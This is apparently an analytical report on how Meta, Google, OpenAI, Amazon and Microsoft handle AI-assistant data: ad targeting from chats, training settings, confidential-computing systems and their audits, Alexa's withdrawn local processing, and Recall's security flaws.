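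OpenAI's deletion promise makes an exception for legal obligations, so complying with the preservation order did not break it. Every company that stores readable chats has to make the same exception. The order did not cover business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs of their requests to preserve. A company is far better protected against such demands if it has nothing readable to hand over.

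During the dispute, OpenAI said it planned to add client-side encryption to ChatGPT, which would encrypt messages on the user's device so that OpenAI could not read the stored copies. Advertising makes this harder because OpenAI's system has to read past chats and memories to choose ads based on them. With client-side encryption, the company would have to match ads on the user's device or in protected hardware, or give up that revenue.

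## Meta: AI conversations as advertising data

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses ordinary conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to select ads. It has also built a separate system for WhatsApp that is supposed to keep even its own engineers from reading what people write. OpenAI has only planned this kind of protection.

### The privacy-focused vision of 2019

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), announced that the company would build its future around private communication. Facebook's *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking* lists six principles. People would have "simple, intimate places" where nobody else could see what they shared. End-to-end encryption would keep out everyone, "including us", and Facebook would not store messages longer than people wanted. The other three principles covered safety, messaging between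 different apps, and keeping sensitive data out of countries with weak human rights records.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that many people doubted Facebook would even want to build a privacy-focused platform, according to Abril (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Improve Facebook Privacy. Sound Familiar?* One reason for doubt was that his 3,166-word essay did not discuss the future of the company's business. Swift (2019), in *Zuckerberg essay on Facebook's future omitted clarity about ad-driven data collection*, found this omission the most remarkable thing about the essay. In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data.

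The 2019 principles dealt with messages between people, and Meta AI did not exist until September 2023. Someone who writes to Meta AI is writing to the company itself, so Meta can read those chats without breaking its promise about encryption. Still, a person who asks an assistant whether to leave their husband may well feel that they are in one of those intimate places.

### What changed on 16 December 2025

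On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the ads and other content they see, such as posts and short videos. Meta (2025) gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. The policy covers speech as well as text. Roytburg (2025) points out in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that this includes what people say to Meta AI through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The policy took effect on 16 December, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would not use earlier conversations.

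Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, that it offered no way to opt out. Users can adjust the ads they see in Ads Preferences, but at launch they could only keep their conversations from being used to select ads by not using Meta AI. OpenAI gives free ChatGPT users slightly more control, since they can stop it from using their past chats for ads.

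Meta promised not to show people ads based on conversations about seven subjects: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The list closely resembles the categories of data that receive extra protection under the GDPR. It leaves out debt, divorce and unemployment, which many people would also prefer to keep from advertisers. As worded, the promise covers only ads, so a conversation about depression could still influence which posts and videos a person sees.

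The exclusion also depends on software that sorts conversations correctly, and many are hard to sort. For example, a request for a halal restaurant is about food but also suggests the user's religion. Meta's announcement does not explain how the company handles such cases.

Meta combines data across the accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center, a shared settings page. If someone has not added their WhatsApp account, Meta does not use their chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp to personalise their other accounts. This separation protects these users, but people who linked their accounts for convenience may not remember doing so.

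Meta introduced the policy in "most regions" and left out the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, at least at first. It gave no reason in its announcement. All three have comprehensive privacy laws, which probably explains the choice.

### Changes during 2026

Shops, game developers and other businesses have long sent Meta records of what people do on their sites, which Meta used to choose ads. In June 2026 Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it would also use these records to personalise people's feeds and Meta AI's responses, starting the following month in the United States and several other countries. A user who talks to Meta AI about camping may therefore see an ad for a tent, and if they buy it, the purchase can influence Meta AI's later responses.

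At the same time, Meta withdrew "Your activity off Meta technologies", a privacy setting that had let users disconnect these records from their accounts. The remaining setting lets them tell Meta not to use the records for personalisation, but does not stop Meta from collecting them (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Meta described the change as "streamlining" two settings that covered similar ground. It also stressed that it was not collecting any new data, which is accurate but does not address the loss of the stronger setting for users who had chosen it.

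New devices may increase how much data counts as an interaction with AI. In September, *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted* (Hutchinson, 2026) described Meta as using "cute characters and fun devices" to get people to adopt an always-on AI recording device. When Meta announced the advertising policy, it assured users that it used the microphone only with their permission and while they were actively using a feature that needed it. That assurance offers much less protection on a device whose main feature is continuous recording.

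### Meta's case for the policy

Meta mainly argues that chats are just another signal. It has personalised Facebook and Instagram for years using what people like and post, so it calls using chats a "natural progression". In Meta's view, asking about hiking can reasonably lead to an ad for boots, just as liking a page about hiking can. Many people would rather see ads for things they want, and advertising keeps the apps free.

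The comparison works well for hiking but less well for more personal subjects, where a conversation reveals much more than a like. Someone who asks for help planning a cheap holiday may mention that they just separated from their partner and are behind on the rent. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy", although they are handing the information to a company.

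Meta also points to its advance notice: it began notifying users in its apps and by email on 7 October, ten weeks before the policy started. Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, told reporters that the company wanted to be "super transparent" even though people already assumed it was using their chats for ads. People may have assumed this, but that does not mean they agreed to it. Notice is most useful to people who can then refuse, and these users could refuse only by giving up the assistant.

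Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, according to Fortune, and Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money through ads or subscriptions. How much the AI chats add to revenue is unknown. Meta reported in *2026* (2026), a post about its recent results, that better ranking of posts and videos had raised views of unpaid content on Facebook by 7% in the last quarter of 2025. The new policy was in force for only 16 of that quarter's 92 days, so chats can have contributed little to the increase. The figure still shows why Meta wants good signals of any kind, since even small improvements matter at its size.

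Bender worried that Meta AI might begin to nudge people into disclosing things that make them easier to target. There is no public evidence that it does. Meta told Roytburg that ads would not appear inside the conversations, which removes one incentive to distort the answers. But Meta still gains from longer, more revealing conversations, wherever the ads appear. Anthropic made this argument about ads in general when it promised to keep them out of Claude.

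In response to critics' concerns about teenagers, a Meta spokesperson said that Instagram puts teenagers on its strictest setting for sensitive content by default, and that the same applies to interactions with AI. This did not answer the critics' question, because the setting limits what teenagers see but does not prevent Meta from using what they say.

### The advocacy groups' letter to the FTC

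On 30 October 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Digital Democracy and 34 other organisations asked the FTC to investigate the policy and make Meta suspend it. Their open letter, EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), is not a formal legal complaint. It relies partly on an existing order binding Meta, which the FTC issued in April 2020 as part of the $5 billion settlement.

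The FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* explains that the order requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. Meta must document the risks and its safeguards, keep the records, and have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. EPIC argues that using chats for ads is clearly a new practice, and a risky one, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and politics. EPIC asked the FTC to say publicly whether the agency had examined Meta's risk assessment.

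This part of the letter is convincing but limited, because the order mostly regulates procedure. If Meta reviewed the policy, wrote down the risks and adopted some safeguards, such as excluding certain subjects, it may have complied even though it gave users no opt-out. EPIC does not allege that Meta skipped the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did because Meta does not have to publish the review.

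The order also forbids Meta from misrepresenting how far it protects the privacy of users' information. EPIC points out that Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 but did not disclose the use of chats for advertising until two years later. Meta had said earlier that it used chats to train its models. In a partial precedent, the FTC had accused Facebook of misrepresenting how it would use phone numbers that people supplied for a security feature. But Meta announced the new use of AI chats before it began and applied it only to later conversations, which makes deception harder to prove.

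Besides the order, the groups relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The injuries they cite are loss of privacy, discrimination through profiling, and a chilling effect on what people say. Meta could reply that people can avoid these injuries by using another chatbot. That argument is somewhat persuasive for adults who read the notice, but much less so for teenagers or people who did not realise that Instagram's built-in assistant feeds data to Meta's advertising system.

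The groups also asked for opt-in consent from adults, a complete ban on making money from minors' chats, and completion of the FTC's 2023 proposal to tighten the 2020 order. Under that proposal, Meta could not use minors' data for ad targeting or its algorithms, and it could not launch new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. These terms would have restricted the chat policy far more than the existing order does. Meta disputed the FTC's grounds for them, writing in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the agency was relying on old coding errors that Meta had found, fixed and reported itself. Meta also wrote that it was adding automation to manual parts of its privacy programme.

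### The official response

The policy took effect on schedule. Gizmodo wrote afterwards that whether the FTC would act "remains an open question", and noted the Trump administration's support for the AI industry. Meta and the FTC have instead publicly disputed whether the agency has the power to change the order at all.

A federal appeals court revived Meta's challenge to the 2023 proposal in May 2025. The FTC had paused its own proceedings by the time EPIC wrote its letter. In April 2026 the government asked a court in Washington to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings from reopening, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The government argued that the law had always allowed the FTC to modify its own orders. A Meta lawyer has also told a federal judge there that only his court has jurisdiction over the settlement,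 as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports. If Meta wins, the FTC will find it harder to add rules on AI chats to the order, even if it agrees with EPIC's letter.

In January 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a letter asking the heads of seven companies, including Meta, how they would protect users from manipulation if they brought advertising into their chatbots. OpenAI's plans to do so had prompted the letter.

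State governments have had more success with Meta over harm to children. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion to nearly every state and territory, according to *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026). It must now offer young users a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. The reforms Smalley describes apply to minors, so adults' conversations with Meta AI remain available for advertising.

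### AI that Meta says it cannot read

WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, which made it difficult to add AI features such as summaries of unread messages. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which uses confidential computing to run a model on these messages without giving the company access to them.

Meta's five requirements for Private Processing (Meta, 2025) are close to those Apple had published for Private Cloud Compute ten months earlier, and a request takes a similar route to the server. Unlike Apple, which keeps its own public record of approved software, Meta has an outside company keep it.

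The features are optional. According to Meta's technical white paper on Private Processing, Meta cannot send messages to the system unless the user takes some action. But in a group chat, one member may want a summary of what the others wrote. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets people stop their messages from being used for AI features, such as mentioning Meta AI in the chat.

Meta also paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the system before the launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protections. In some cases the server loaded data that the phone's check did not cover, so a malicious insider at Meta could have changed what the server did and the phone would still have accepted it as genuine. Meta fixed 16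 problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, with a published explanation for each.

The audit gives reasons for both concern and confidence. The first version of the system, which was meant to keep Meta out, had flaws that could have let Meta's own staff in. But Meta let outsiders look for flaws, fixed the serious ones and allowed the results to be published. When Apple extended its own system to Google's machines in June 2026, nobody had published an independent audit of that part. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work, but only with great care over details, and that outsiders still cannot fully reproduce and check Meta's software.

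In May 2026 Meta went further and applied the technology to conversations with the assistant itself. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in which "not even Meta" can read the conversation. Meta does not save these chats, and the messages disappear by default. Meta said that other companies' incognito modes still let those companies see the questions and answers. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* adds that Meta's logging systems and commercial operations cannot access the contents, so Meta cannot use them for ads.

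| What the user writes | Can Meta read it? | May Meta use it to choose ads? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message to a friend | No, by design | No |
| WhatsApp messages summarised through Private Processing | No, by design | No |
| Incognito Chat with Meta AI | No, by design | No |
| Ordinary Meta AI chat on WhatsApp, account not linked | Yes | Not on the user's other accounts |
| Ordinary Meta AI chat on WhatsApp, account linked | Yes | Yes, except on the excluded subjects |
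| Ordinary Meta AI chat on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger | Yes | Yes, except on the excluded subjects |

Incognito Chat lets people who have it use Meta AI without supplying data for ads, an option that did not exist when the policy began. It is still a poor substitute for an opt-out because users have to choose it for each conversation, they lose the record afterwards, and Meta announced it only for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, not for the assistant inside Facebook and Instagram.

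### Why Meta treats the conversations differently

Meta protected WhatsApp messages mainly to keep a promise it had already made. It wrote in 2025 that it built Private Processing to offer AI features while "preserving WhatsApp's core privacy promise" that nobody outside a conversation can read it. Meta had built that promise into the app, so reading messages to summarise them would have meant openly abandoning it. Meta never made such a promise about ordinary chats with Meta AI, and it could start using them for ads by updating a policy and notifying people.

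Revenue probably matters as well, though this explanation is partly inferred. It is documented that Meta depends on advertising and that Zuckerberg wanted Meta AI to pay for itself. Meta therefore seems to lose little revenue by making WhatsApp messages unreadable to itself, because it could not read them for advertising before either. Doing the same for every chat with Meta AI would mean giving up a new source of data just as the company was spending billions on the models. No published Meta document makes this comparison.

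The difference in legal risk is also an inference. If Meta told users that nobody could read their messages and then read them, it would clearly violate the 2020 order's ban on misrepresentation, after paying $5 billion over an earlier order. Using Meta AI chats for ads is legally safer in the United States because Meta has disclosed it. The countries left out at launch fit this explanation, but Meta has not confirmed it.

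None of these reasons fully explains Incognito Chat, since Meta had not previously promised to keep conversations with its assistant secret. Meta's stated reason is that people ask AI sensitive questions about topics such as health, loans and careers. Meta may also lose less advertising data from a private mode than it appears to. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each have a sensitive question, but only 40 would ask it in a chat Meta can read. If all 100 use Incognito Chat, Meta loses data from 40 conversations and gains 60 conversations that would not have happened otherwise. If half of the 40 are about health, Meta could not have used those for ads anyway, so it loses usable advertising data from only 20.

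Incognito Chat would make less commercial sense for Meta if people also used it for holiday plans and shopping questions. Disappearing messages discourage that, because someone planning a trip over several weeks wants to find the conversation again. The design leaves the conversations most useful to advertisers in the ordinary chat, though Meta may have chosen it purely for privacy.

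## Google: protected processing beside data collection in Gemini

Google, like Meta, runs a few AI features on a system designed to keep its own staff out, and the rest on ordinary servers. It introduced the protected system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The system handles some features of Google's Pixel phones and discards the data afterwards. Google saves most conversations with its assistant, the Gemini app, and trains models on them unless the user opts out.

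### What the Keep Activity setting controls

One setting, Keep Activity, controls whether Google saves a user's Gemini chats and whether it trains on them. Google turns it on by default for users aged 18 or over. While it is on, Google keeps chats for 18 months by default, or for up to three years if human reviewers have read them.

The same switch controls storage and training, so a user who refuses training also loses their chat history, and Gemini can no longer connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps or YouTube. Gemini can still make calls, send messages and operate basic functions of the phone. Google could separate the two choices, since OpenAI and Anthropic both let people keep their history while refusing training.

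Google is stricter about recordings. It uses audio to improve its services only if the user opts in, and the same rule applies to video and shared screens from Gemini Live, the spoken mode. But the Keep Activity setting covers transcripts, so by default Google may train on what people said, though not on the audio. Apple made the same distinction for Siri after 2019.

Keep Activity also covers some material that is easy to overlook. Gemini can operate certain Android apps, for instance to book a taxi, and takes screenshots as it works. Google says trained reviewers look at these screenshots, which may include anything visible in the app. Google may also train on chats that users import from other assistants. Someone who refused training at OpenAI and then moved their history to Gemini would therefore make those chats available to Google for training, unless they changed the setting there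 too.

Even with Keep Activity off, Google stores chats for 72 hours. If the user sends feedback, it also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files and any data from connected apps. Whether the setting is on or off, Google also anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, but it may use purchases made through Gemini to do so, depending on the user's Google Wallet and Google Pay settings.

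### Personal Intelligence

Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced a feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google launched it on 14 January as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, described using it at a tyre shop. He said any chatbot could have found the tyre size for his minivan, but Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres because it had found family road trips in his photos. When he needed his licence plate number, Gemini read it from a picture.

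More access makes an assistant more useful partly because the assistant can combine sources. An email shows which hotel someone has booked, and their Maps history shows what they like to eat, so Gemini needs both to recommend a restaurant they would enjoy near the hotel. Four connected sources can form six pairs, and a fifth adds four more. Most pairs don't help with any given question, but each new source can make the existing ones more valuable.

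With more data, Gemini can also make more wrong guesses. Woodward describes a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course but goes there only to watch their son. Gemini infers that the parent is a keen golfer. He also warns that Gemini may misread changes in relationships, such as a divorce.

Personal Intelligence is opt-in. Users choose which apps to connect and can turn personalisation off for a single chat, but it is on again in the next one. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that the invitations kept coming after its writer had decided against it. People who accept may have to loosen other settings first. Under Google's requirements as of March 2026, users had to have Keep Activity on. To connect Photos, they also had to let Google group pictures by face and estimate missing locations, and they had to mark which face was theirs.

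Woodward argues that the feature is private partly because the data "already lives at Google", so users do not have to send it to another company. That is an advantage, but the feature also gives Google new uses for the data. Text from an old email that Gmail previously only stored can now appear in a Gemini answer, which reviewers may read and Google may use for training.

Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly" on a user's inbox or photo library, and that Google trains on limited information such as prompts and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data. In his example, Google wants the model to learn how to find a licence plate number without learning the number itself. But Gemini's reply contained the number, so Google has to filter or obscure it to keep it out of the training data.

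Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* states more explicitly that Google trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences Gemini draws from emails, files and photos to answer a question. If an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". Human reviewers may see the same material. Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in it, but still advises people not to connect apps containing confidential information they would not want used for training, which most people's inboxes contain.

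PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* accepts Google's distinction between training on an inbox and training on what Gemini takes from it, but its writer still would not connect her own data. The distinction protects the thousands of emails that Gemini never uses in an answer, but gives much less protection to the emails Gemini does use, which are likely to include bookings, bills and medical appointments.

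Whether Google trains on a user's content also depends on where they ask the question. Gmail, Docs and Drive have a built-in version of Gemini, and Google promises in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* not to use people's content there to train generative models. Google does not train on an email that someone asks Gemini to summarise inside Gmail, but it may if they ask the Gemini app about the same email with Keep Activity on. Google similarly promises organisations that pay for its office software that it will neither train on their content outside their own domain nor let people review it without permission.

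### How Private AI Compute works

Some Pixel features need data even more sensitive than email. Google's technical paper *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists surrounding sound, end-to-end encrypted messages and whatever is on the screen. Google used to process such data on the phone, but wanted to use Gemini models too large for a phone. It built Private AI Compute to run them in its data centres with the same assurances as processing on the phone.

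The first two features to use Private AI Compute were Magic Cue and Recorder. Magic Cue, on the Pixel 10, finds details in a person's messages, email and calendar and suggests them when they seem useful. Recorder uses the system to summarise transcripts in more languages. Google promised in its announcement, *Private AI Compute*, that sensitive data would be "accessible only to you and no one else, not even Google".

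A request travels as follows:

1. The phone sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's IP address from Google. A single-use token shows that the phone is genuine without identifying its owner.
2. The phone encrypts the request with a key built into its software. Keystore, a Google service that guards cryptographic keys, holds the matching key needed to open it.
3. Keystore opens the request only for a server approved by Borg Prime, the system that manages all computing jobs on Google's network. Borg Prime first checks the server's attestation.
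4. Isolated servers pass the request to a Gemini model on Google's own AI chips. A safety filter, also on isolated servers, checks the answer before it goes back to the phone.
5. The servers hold the data only in memory and discard it when the session ends.

The main difference from Apple's Private Cloud Compute is in the third step. An iPhone checks the server's attestation itself, against a public log of approved software. In Google's original design, the phone trusted a key, and Google's internal systems checked the server.

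### What the auditors found

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system before launch. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and September, including the public summary. They reviewed the overall design, the encryption, the relay and the rules on staff access. They did not examine the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates many of the servers.

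The auditors reported 11 problems, none of which they rated high or critical. Two of the three rated medium could let an attacker overload the system, but would not expose anyone's data. The third affects privacy: an insider could try to identify who sent a request by comparing when phones asked for tokens with when the request reached the model. If 5,000 phones had asked for tokens at about the right moment, the insider would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of guessing correctly, but if only one had, the insider would know who sent it. Google replied that its large number of users makes such matching difficult, but the auditors noted that people with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading very large documents, would be easier to identify.

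The auditors had to rely on Google for some checks. Google crashed three programs while sharing its screen to show that a crashing program did not save users' data. The auditors also looked briefly at more than 370 internal services that the system was allowed to contact, often with little information about what each one did.

Their main conclusion was that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against the company itself. Outsiders could access users' data only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by making Borg Prime approve a server that copied requests elsewhere. The promise that "not even Google" can see the data is therefore accurate for Google's engineers and administrators, but too strong for the company as a whole.

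Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a chip's maker can build in a way to extract data. Mathematical methods that let a computer process data without being able to read it are far too slow for modern AI models. Apple has the same power over the servers it designs, but it publishes their software, so outsiders have a chance of noticing a change. At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors it had admitted could check whether someone had tampered with Private AI Compute. Google had published digests, which are short fingerprints of the software, and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Until they can, users depend more on Google's honesty than Apple's customers do on Apple's.

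### The same question on both systems

Suppose a friend texts a traveller to ask when their flight lands, and the answer is in the traveller's confirmation email. Magic Cue might suggest the arrival time, using Private AI Compute if the phone can't process the request alone. The traveller could also ask the Gemini app, with Gmail connected.

| | Magic Cue, using Private AI Compute | Gemini app, with Gmail connected |
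|---|---|---|
| Can Google's staff read the request? | No, by design | Yes, reviewers see a subset |
| How long does Google keep it? | Until the session ends | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if reviewed |
| May Google train on it? | No; it can collect only anonymous statistics | Yes, including on excerpts from the email |
| How can the user refuse? | Stop using the feature | Turn off Keep Activity, which also disconnects Gmail |

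A flight confirmation is also the kind of short, relevant email that Gemini might use in full. In both cases, Google still stores the original in Gmail, so Private AI Compute protects only the processing. The protection makes a bigger difference for the friend's message if it was end-to-end encrypted, because Google had no readable copy of it.

### Why ordinary Gemini chats stay outside

Google has not published a full list of what Private AI Compute covers, and BGR's *Google Finally Introduces Its Own Version Of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* found it unclear which Gemini features would move to it. Ordinary Gemini chats cannot be among them, since Google saves them and lets reviewers read some. The same is true of Personal Intelligence. Google already had the 72-hour and three-year retention periods in April 2024 (Google, 2024), so it added the protected system without replacing the older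 one.

Google said it built Private AI Compute to give features that had run on the phone more computing power without weakening their privacy. This explains why Magic Cue is protected, but the reason the Gemini app isn't has to be inferred.

Technical limits are probably not the main obstacle to protecting Gemini chats with Private AI Compute. Google says the system runs its latest Gemini models and that its infrastructure can serve millions of requests per second. Private AI Compute discards each request, and people want to return to old Gemini chats, but Apple's Siri AI both discards requests and lets users return to old chats. Apple runs part of Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud, so Google hosts machines that give Siri's users a protection Gemini's users lack.

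The cost of Private AI Compute is harder to judge because Google gives no figures. It uses the same kind of chips as Google's other AI services, which should limit the extra expense. But engineers have more trouble fixing a fault when they cannot see the request that caused it.

Competition with Apple for buyers of expensive phones may help explain why Google built Private AI Compute. Google announced it 17 months after Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, and made very similar promises. No Google document confirms this motive.

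Google more likely leaves Gemini chats where they are because the data is valuable. It openly uses the chats to improve its models, and it would lose access to the text of any it moved to Private AI Compute. It gave up nothing comparable when it used Private AI Compute for Magic Cue, because that feature's data had previously stayed on the phone. Meta was in much the same position when it protected WhatsApp messages that it already could not read.

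Google's treatment of temporary chats suggests that training is only part of the explanation. Google does not train on these chats, so it could move them to Private AI Compute without losing any training data, much as Meta did with Incognito Chat. Instead it stores them briefly, and reviewers may read them for safety reasons. Private AI Compute can filter a harmful answer, but by design it cannot determine whether two requests came from the same person, so misuse spread over many chats would be much harder to find.

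## Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Recall: a setting withdrawn and a launch postponed

Google built Private AI Compute to protect sensitive data that used to stay on the phone. In 2025, Amazon also moved data from customers' devices to its servers when it withdrew a setting that had let some Echo speaker owners avoid sending it their voice recordings. It offered them only a promise to delete the recordings. By contrast, Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots, in 2024 after security researchers showed how easily a thief could copy the data.

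### The Echo setting

Most people talk to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, through an Echo speaker or display, which sends a recording of each request to Amazon's servers. If the owner turned on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", the Echo processed the recording on the device instead.

Some audio still left the house when the setting was on. *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes Amazon's help text, which lists the exceptions as calls, messages and announcements, the samples that teach Alexa to recognise a voice, and the home security feature Alexa Guard. Tsai compared the setting to recent versions of Siri, which as far as he could tell process speech on the iPhone and send Apple only a transcript.

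The setting was available only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only to customers in the United States who used them in English, according to techyes' *Amazon echo discontinues do not send voice recording setting*. The news summary *Amazon to End Alexa’s Local Processing*, from Particle.news, reports that less than 0.03% of customers used it.

That figure is weak evidence of how many people wanted the setting. If, for example, only 5% of customers owned a suitable device, 0.03% of all customers would be 0.6% of those who could have used it. Many of those who could have used it had probably never heard of it. Even Tsai, a software developer, didn't learn that his Echo Dot had the setting until Amazon announced its end.

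Amazon emailed people who used the setting on 14 March 2025 and withdrew the setting two weeks later. The company was preparing Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on generative AI. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* quotes Amazon's explanation that the new features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

This explains only part of the decision. A large language model does not fit in a speaker, so Alexa+ has to send something to a server. But the Echo could have kept converting speech to text and sent only the text. Amazon may have wanted the audio because a model can detect hesitation or tone in it, or it may not have wanted to maintain separate software for so few people. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) also links the change to Amazon's efforts to make a profit from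 its popular speakers.

Amazon moved the affected users to another setting, "Don't save recordings", under which its servers receive each recording and delete it after Alexa has handled the request. SC Media's *Amazon to remove local voice processing for Echo devices* adds that Amazon would erase these users' stored recordings and disable Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking so that Alexa can personalise its answers. Anyone who wants Voice ID must now let Amazon save recordings. Similarly, Gemini users who refuse to let Google train on their chats also lose their chat history.

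These users also lost a commitment that outsiders could partly check. A researcher monitoring a home network might have noticed an Echo uploading audio when it should not, but nobody outside Amazon can see whether Amazon deletes a recording.

### The settlement over children's recordings

Amazon had already faced legal action over its promises about deletion. On 31 May 2023 the US government announced that it had settled charges that Amazon had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. According to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023), more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept their voice recordings and locations indefinitely, even when a profile was no longer in use. Privacy and children's groups had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

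The FTC said Amazon had not followed its stated practices and so had not given parents truthful information about their ability to have their children's data deleted. Samuel Levine, the agency's head of consumer protection, accused the company of "flouting parents' deletion requests" and said it had "sacrificed privacy for profits", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law.

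The $25 million penalty came to about $31 for each child with a profile. The permanent injunction described in the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* may matter more. The settlement bars Amazon from misrepresenting how it handles voice data, and from using voice data to create or improve any product once a customer has told it to delete that data. Amazon also had to delete children's inactive accounts.

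The settlement makes the promise behind "Don't save recordings" somewhat more credible. If Amazon secretly kept those recordings, it would probably be violating a court order as well as its own policy, and the penalty would be higher. But the settlement did not prevent Amazon from withdrawing local processing.

### Recall's first design

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. Recall took and stored a screenshot every few seconds, and a model on the computer analysed the contents. The owner could later search for a half-remembered document or web page by describing it, an ability Microsoft called a "photographic memory".

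As Microsoft described it, Recall was very private. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) said that the screenshots stayed on the computer and that the company never received them or trained AI on them. Apple had used the same approach to make Siri more private.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, got Recall running before its release and looked at what it stored. His main finding, published in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, was that Recall extracted the text from each screenshot and wrote it, unencrypted, to a database in the user's own folder. Windows encrypted the disk, but that protects only against someone who steals the laptop. While the owner is signed in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malicious ones.

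Criminals already use programs called infostealers to collect passwords from infected computers, and Beaumont tried one on his own Recall data. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to stop it, and by then it had copied everything. When compressed, the text from several days of activity took up about 90 kilobytes. If that covered five days, a year would fit in under 7 megabytes, roughly the size of a couple of photographs.

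Other tests confirmed that the data was easy to reach. Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss technologist, wrote a tool that could copy a day's screenshots in at most two seconds, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*. Andrew Cunningham, a reporter, used an administrator account to open another user's screenshots on the same PC and only had to dismiss a warning (Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*). A violent partner sharing the computer could have done the same, and Beaumont wrote that privacy specialists were extremely worried about such households.

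Recall also kept messages that their senders had deleted or set to disappear. Microsoft called Recall optional, but it was on unless the owner clicked through options during setup to turn it off. Beaumont reported that it was on by default for organisations too.

Microsoft was apparently keeping its commitment not to collect Recall's screenshots, since nobody showed that it had received any. But on-device processing protects people only from the software's supplier, not from thieves or relatives, who can find far more on a computer that keeps a searchable record of everything on the screen.

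### Postponement and redesign

Regulators began asking Microsoft about Recall within two days of the announcement (Meyer, 2024, *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*). On 7 June, Microsoft said it would make Recall opt-in, encrypt the search database and require people to prove their identity before opening it. Six days later, and five days before the planned release, it withdrew Recall from the launch and said volunteer testers in its Windows Insider programme would get it first.

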